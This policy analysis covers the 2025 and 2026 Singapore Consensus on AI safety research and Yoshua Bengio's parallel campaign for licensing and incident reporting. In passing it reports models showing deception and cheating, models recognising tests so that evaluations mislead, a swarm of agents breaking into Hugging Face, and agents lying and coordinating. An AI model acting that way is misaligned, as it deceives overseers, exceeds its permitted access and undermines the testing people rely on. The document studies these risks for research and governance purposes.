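Despite the word "priorities" in the title, Song and colleagues do not rank the topics or give budgets or deadlines. They do single out some work as important or neglected, such as better measurement of risk and the use of deliberately flawed models to test safety methods. But a funder with money for one project could not use the text to choose between, for example, stopping rivals from copying a model through its outputs and ensuring that a powerful agent does not resist shutdown.

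The IMDA officials insist in *Strengthening global AI Safety* that the Consensus is "not merely a list of ideas". They have a point, because it groups the topics, describes the limits of current methods and often suggests a next step. This is useful to a researcher looking for a problem but less useful for deciding what matters most, so the criticism holds on that point.

A ranking would have been hard to agree on, because experts who disagree so widely about loss of control would also disagree about how urgently the control of very powerful AI needs study. The areas of mutual interest favour some topics over others, but these are the topics rivals can most easily share, which may not be the most urgent.

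The Singapore Consensus explicitly excludes policy research, though it describes technical solutions as necessary but not sufficient for safety. It doesn't explain the exclusion. The most likely reason is that officials and researchers from rival countries could agree on research problems much more easily than on laws. Singapore also had other channels for governance, including the working group on AI that it chairs for the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

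Some of the research the Consensus recommends bears closely on policy. It calls for work on risk thresholds, incident reporting, and chips with built-in mechanisms that could help verify compliance with international agreements. A government that wanted to license powerful AI, as Bengio had urged in *Science*, would need most of these tools. The Consensus takes no position on whether governments should use them for licensing.

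## The second Consensus and Bengio's public campaign, 2026

Bengio's team published the second edition of the Report in early February 2026, shortly before India's AI Impact Summit in Delhi. They had published an interim update in October 2025 because they thought the field was moving too fast for an annual report. The new edition described AI as stronger but still uneven. According to BetaKit's *Bengio-led AI safety report warns of growing risks amid rapid capability gains*, leading systems could pass law and medical licensing exams but had trouble counting the objects in a picture.

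The evidence on risk had changed more. The January 2025 edition had reported broad agreement that AI systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control. A year later, Bengio told the newsletter Transformer that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" (*Yoshua Bengio: 'The ball is in policymakers' hands'*, 2026). Some leading models now showed early signs of deception and cheating. Models were also getting better at recognising tests, which made pre-release testing less informative.

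As an example of how far safeguards lagged, Bengio cited a series of cyberattacks in late 2025 in which a group allegedly sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. He said AI had become useful to hackers much faster than anyone had learned to detect and block such use.

### The Delhi session

On 20 February, Bengio presented the Report at a summit session with Singapore's minister Josephine Teo; Alondra Nelson, a senior adviser to the Report; and Adam Beaumont, the director of the UK's AI Security Institute. When the moderator asked him what had changed most since 2025, he named agents. Digital Watch's rough transcript, *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight* both quote him as saying, "Having AIs that are more autonomous means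 less oversight." A person usually reads a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but an agent may work alone for days with passwords and internet access.

Bengio also said a step was missing between the Report and political decisions. He wanted scientists to set out reasonable policy options, including doing nothing, and the likely consequences of each, without recommending one.

When an audience member asked about national sovereignty in AI, Bengio spoke approvingly of "the kinds of agreements that Singapore has been leading", in which parties from many countries agree on principles. He probably meant the Consensus, though he did not name it. He added that the world would eventually need international agreements and the technology to verify them, and that it was far from having either. He seems to have valued Singapore's work as an early step towards much stronger agreements.

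Teo argued that cooperation in South-East Asia should instead begin with "near and present dangers", according to the official text of her answers, *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level* (Teo, 2026). She said nearly every policymaker she met was upset about harmful AI-generated images, and she feared losing their attention if the discussion became too theoretical. She also announced the second Exchange, where she expected systems of many interacting agents to feature prominently. The resulting text covers both her concerns and Bengio's.

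### The May Exchange

The second Exchange ran from 17 to 19 May 2026, according to IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026*, at a hotel on Singapore's Sentosa island. More than 100 people from 13 countries took part. The resulting document (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is dated July, so its editors had weeks to revise it after the meeting, compared with twelve days in 2025.

Bengio sat on a steering committee of 14, and his name again comes first because the list is alphabetical. All eight members of the 2025 committee returned. The six newcomers made it less academic and more Chinese:

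- Andrew Yao, who had worked with Bengio on the International Dialogues on AI Safety
- Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Lab
- Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation
- Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading Western AI companies set up
- Lee Wan Sie of IMDA
- Mohan Kankanhalli of the National University of Singapore

The committee is described as doing less than its 2025 predecessor, which prepared the consultation draft. The 2026 document was an update of an existing text, and the committee received it for comment along with everyone else at the conference. Individual members may have done more than this description records, but it gives no reason to credit Bengio with a larger role than in 2025.

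The lead writers were Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, who had also been among the writing coordinators in 2025, and Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI. The contributors also include Stephen Clare, who is listed under the Report and whose name follows Bengio's on its second edition, and Sam Ramadori of LawZero. Bengio's two main projects, the Report and LawZero, were therefore both represented, though the document doesn't record who suggested what.

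Singapore's government gave Bengio less prominence than it had a year earlier. In her opening speech at the International Scientific Exchange, Minister Josephine Teo named only one scientist, Max Tegmark, whom she had met that morning (Teo, 2026). More importantly, she said there had been offers to fund the research that the Consensus prioritised, though she did not say who had made them or how much they had offered. If the money arrives, somebody will have to choose among the topics, which the first edition avoided doing.

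Bengio's best-publicised appearance that week was at the ATxSummit, the government's annual technology conference, held on 20 and 21 May. He spoke for half an hour with Simon Chesterman, a vice provost of the National University of Singapore. The programme, ATxSG's *Fireside Chat*, billed the conversation as drawing on both the Report and his research at LawZero. *Governance, trust and the rise of agentic AI* (Chng, 2026) reports that he warned of misalignment, the gap between what developers optimise a system to do and what people want from it. He thought the gap could widen dangerously as systems became more autonomous.

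The Straits Times' *AI pioneer calls for digital trails and clearer accountability for AI agents* adds that he was contributing to the discussions for the Consensus. His call closely matches two of the new document's principles for managing agents, that people should be able to trace an agent's identity and audit its actions. Bengio may have brought the idea to the meeting or picked it up there.

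### What changed in the text

The fourth research area in the 2026 edition is societal resilience, meaning preparation for the failures and misuse that prevention does not stop. Much of this was previously classed as control, but the Singapore Consensus moved it because incidents had multiplied during the year. The Consensus calls for research on measures including patching vulnerable software faster, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and sharing reports of serious incidents.

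Misuse also gets much more attention. According to the 2026 Consensus, new AI models had raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 percent, and several developers could no longer rule out a "high" risk that their models would help someone make a biological weapon. Open-weight models were an estimated 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Criminals may therefore have access to the capabilities of today's closed models within a year, with no company monitoring their use.

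The main new problem with loss of control is that tests are becoming less trustworthy. Apollo Research found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 often generated statements that it was being tested, and concluded that the test results could not be reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Developers also increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, so the second Consensus calls for ways to check the supervising systems.

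The first Consensus presented Bengio's Scientist AI research as only one option for checking agents. The second edition lists the research directions that experts judge most urgent, including six under loss of control. One is using non-agentic AI systems as safer guardrails for agents. The entry does not name Bengio, but this is the central idea of Scientist AI. The idea has moved from an option to a priority, alongside the five other entries under loss of control and dozens more in other policy areas.

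The new edition also corrects the number of governments behind the Report from 33 to 29, though it keeps the word "backed".

A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. If a company lets an agent pay its invoices, for example, *least privilege* means the agent can access the payments account but not the personnel files. *Traceable identity* and *auditability* mean staff can tell which agent made a payment and reconstruct why. *Interruptibility* means they can stop the agent partway through. The other six principles are validated deployment, adversarial resilience (withstanding attempts to hijack the agent), multi-agent stability, runtime assurance (checks while the agent works), legibility and human oversight.

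The companion report draws partly on what leading developers said about their own practices. This makes its advice practical, but such accounts are weak evidence of whether the practices work. The report acknowledges that the evidence is much better for some principles than for others, and that multi-agent systems remain an open research problem.

### An agenda, but not a policy

The 2026 Consensus describes itself as an "agenda-focused complement" to the Report. As in 2025, the Report presents the evidence and the Consensus sets out the research agenda, but the companion report adds advice on what companies deploying agents can do in the meantime. This arrangement works for both documents because the Report may not recommend policy and the Consensus does not have to establish the evidence from scratch.

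The Consensus describes itself as "not a policy document" and again leaves out research on policy, but it comes closer to policy than the first edition did. A note sorts the research into seven areas that officials would recognise, such as child safety and cyber misuse. According to the note, the science on child safety is fairly mature, and the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt it. The summary adds that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough "without stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms". That is a conclusion about policy, although the Consensus leaves the choice of incentives open. Neither document supplies the list of options that Bengio had asked for in Delhi, which would fill this gap.

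### What Bengio asked for in the autumn

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In a post of 11 September, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio attributed this kind of behaviour to two training methods he had warned about before. Models learn to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals, and are then rewarded for completing tasks and pleasing human raters. He added that agents with overlapping goals benefit from communicating with each other. Bengio called these explanations hypotheses. If they are right, more capable agents will misbehave more seriously unless developers change their training methods.

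Four days later, he told the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of AI. In the interview, published in The Korea Times as *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he compared AI to nuclear weapons and called for "institutions, treaties, and democratic safeguards". The next day, Canada and Germany awarded LawZero 300 million Canadian dollars (about 216 million US dollars), several times its initial funding.

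Bengio made his most specific demands at the UN Security Council on 23 September. The table lists the demands from *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* beside the closest items in the 2026 Consensus.

| Bengio's demand | Closest item in the Consensus |
|---|---|
| Governments license frontier AI, as they do medicine, aviation and nuclear energy | Research on risk thresholds and clear red lines |
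| Developers show independent experts that a system is safe to train and safe to deploy | Research on better tests, and on secure access for outside testers |
| Developers report all security incidents, using a common definition | Shared incident reporting |
| Developers carry liability insurance | A general call for stronger incentives and accountability |
| International agreements guarantee safe designs | Research on hardware that lets companies or states prove they keep commitments |

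Bengio's campaign and the second Consensus cover many of the same subjects, but Bengio wanted governments to impose duties, while the Consensus mostly identifies the knowledge and tools they would need to do so. He also named concentration of power as one of three global threats, alongside misuse and loss of control, but it is not among the seven policy areas in the Consensus.

The demand for proof of safety is by far the most radical. Under ordinary testing, a developer who looks for dangers and finds none may go ahead. Bengio would require the developer to show, even before training, that no dangers exist. According to the Consensus, tests cannot yet predict a model's worst behaviour, and some models change how they act when they detect a test. If governments applied the rule strictly, few if any developers of the most advanced systems could meet it, and it would probably act as a pause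 until the science improved. Bengio might well accept that result, but it is hard to imagine the contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba and Huawei signing a document that asked for it.

Bengio did not mention Singapore or the Consensus in the speech or in the AFP interview. The omission suggests that he did not need the Consensus to make his case. It is weak evidence of his opinion of the document, since a short speech has little room for references.

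### Neutral chair and campaigner

By September, Bengio had a second post that required neutrality. He and the journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner, co-chair the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 experts from 37 countries. Mila reports that the panel published its preliminary findings on 1 July and that, like the Report, they contained no policy recommendations.

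At the launch, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why the panel had not said whether an international body should examine AI models before their release. According to the United Nations transcript, Bengio replied that making recommendations is not the panel's role. If it made them, he said, "our work would become very politicized", which would damage the panel's ability to provide evidence. Twelve weeks later, he told the Security Council that developers must prove their systems safe to independent experts before deploying them.

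He was speaking for himself in September, so he broke no promise. But his own argument in July makes the combination awkward, because if recommendations make a panel's science look political, recommendations from its co-chair could do the same. Donald Trump had dismissed warnings about AI risk as "hoaxes" that month, and a government that agrees with Trump can now cite the speech as a reason to ignore both reports. The timing was also unfortunate, because a day earlier AFP had reported, in a story Deccan Chronicle ran as *Facts Over Fear* (2026), that the UN panel was warning against "apocalyptic" rhetoric about AI.

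The most direct criticism of Bengio's many roles concerns money and oversight more than campaigning. In *One Expert, Many Seats*, Kahl (2026) points out that in April 2025 the British government announced a £720,000 contract for Mila, awarded without competition, and gave Bengio's position as chair of the Report as its first reason. Bengio also joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a programme that funds research, including a project he leads at LawZero. Kahl accepts that each role may be properly governed, but objects that there is no evidence that anyone checks how the roles fit together. Such a check seems reasonable to ask of a government that pays for the Report's secretariat.

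Two days after the speech, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close links between the UN panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The charge is against the panel as a whole, but it is uncomfortable for a co-chair who had just asked the Security Council for "true scientific independence from the companies".

In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects instead to the neutral half of the arrangement. He argues that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train it, which made its attempt at neutrality political. On this view, banning recommendations doesn't keep politics out of a report, because definitions also influence what governments do. Bengio did not answer Salvaggio by name, but he wrote in his September post that his wording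 was not meant to absolve developers, and he blamed the behaviour of AI agents on the path their companies had chosen.

He has generally replied that other people keep his opinions in check. In Delhi he said everyone is biased, himself included, so scientists need a group who can catch each other's unsupported claims. Ressa made a similar point about the UN panel, where the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. She called the outcome "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Bengio also tries to separate his roles in public. He told Transformer that he was speaking as a researcher, not as the Report's chair, when he said an international agreement was in countries' rational interest.

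This is a good defence of the texts. The Report has discussed loss of control in more measured terms than Bengio's speeches, as one would expect if the process worked. It defends the arrangement less well, because the Report's rules give him the final say over its contents, and few listeners will keep track of which role he is speaking in. This is less of a problem for the Consensus, because he is one of 14 on its committee, others lead the writing, and it takes no position on the laws he is campaigning for.

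### Does seeking agreement cause delay?

Another objection is that waiting for scientific agreement gives companies time to build dangerous systems without regulation. Stephen Casper, a lead writer of the 2026 Consensus, had made a version of this argument with David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They pointed out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries had used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They also argued that governments will neglect the risks that are hardest to study if they demand strong proof of harm before acting. They wanted the first AI regulations to produce more evidence, for example by making developers disclose information that outsiders need to assess risks.

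A company that opposes a safety rule can easily misuse the Consensus's list of open research problems by arguing that the science is unfinished. The 2026 edition makes that harder because it says that existing methods could have prevented many incidents. It also notes that the EU's AI Act already requires risk assessment, so legislators have not had to wait for researchers to agree on everything.

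The objection applies more to the licensing in Bengio's programme than to the incident reporting. Governments could require incident reporting now, since it needs only a common definition of an incident and somewhere to send the reports, and it would supply evidence that researchers lack. Licensing is harder because a regulator must decide what counts as safe enough. Governments need some of the research in the Consensus to make that decision, unless they are prepared to refuse licences until the research is done.
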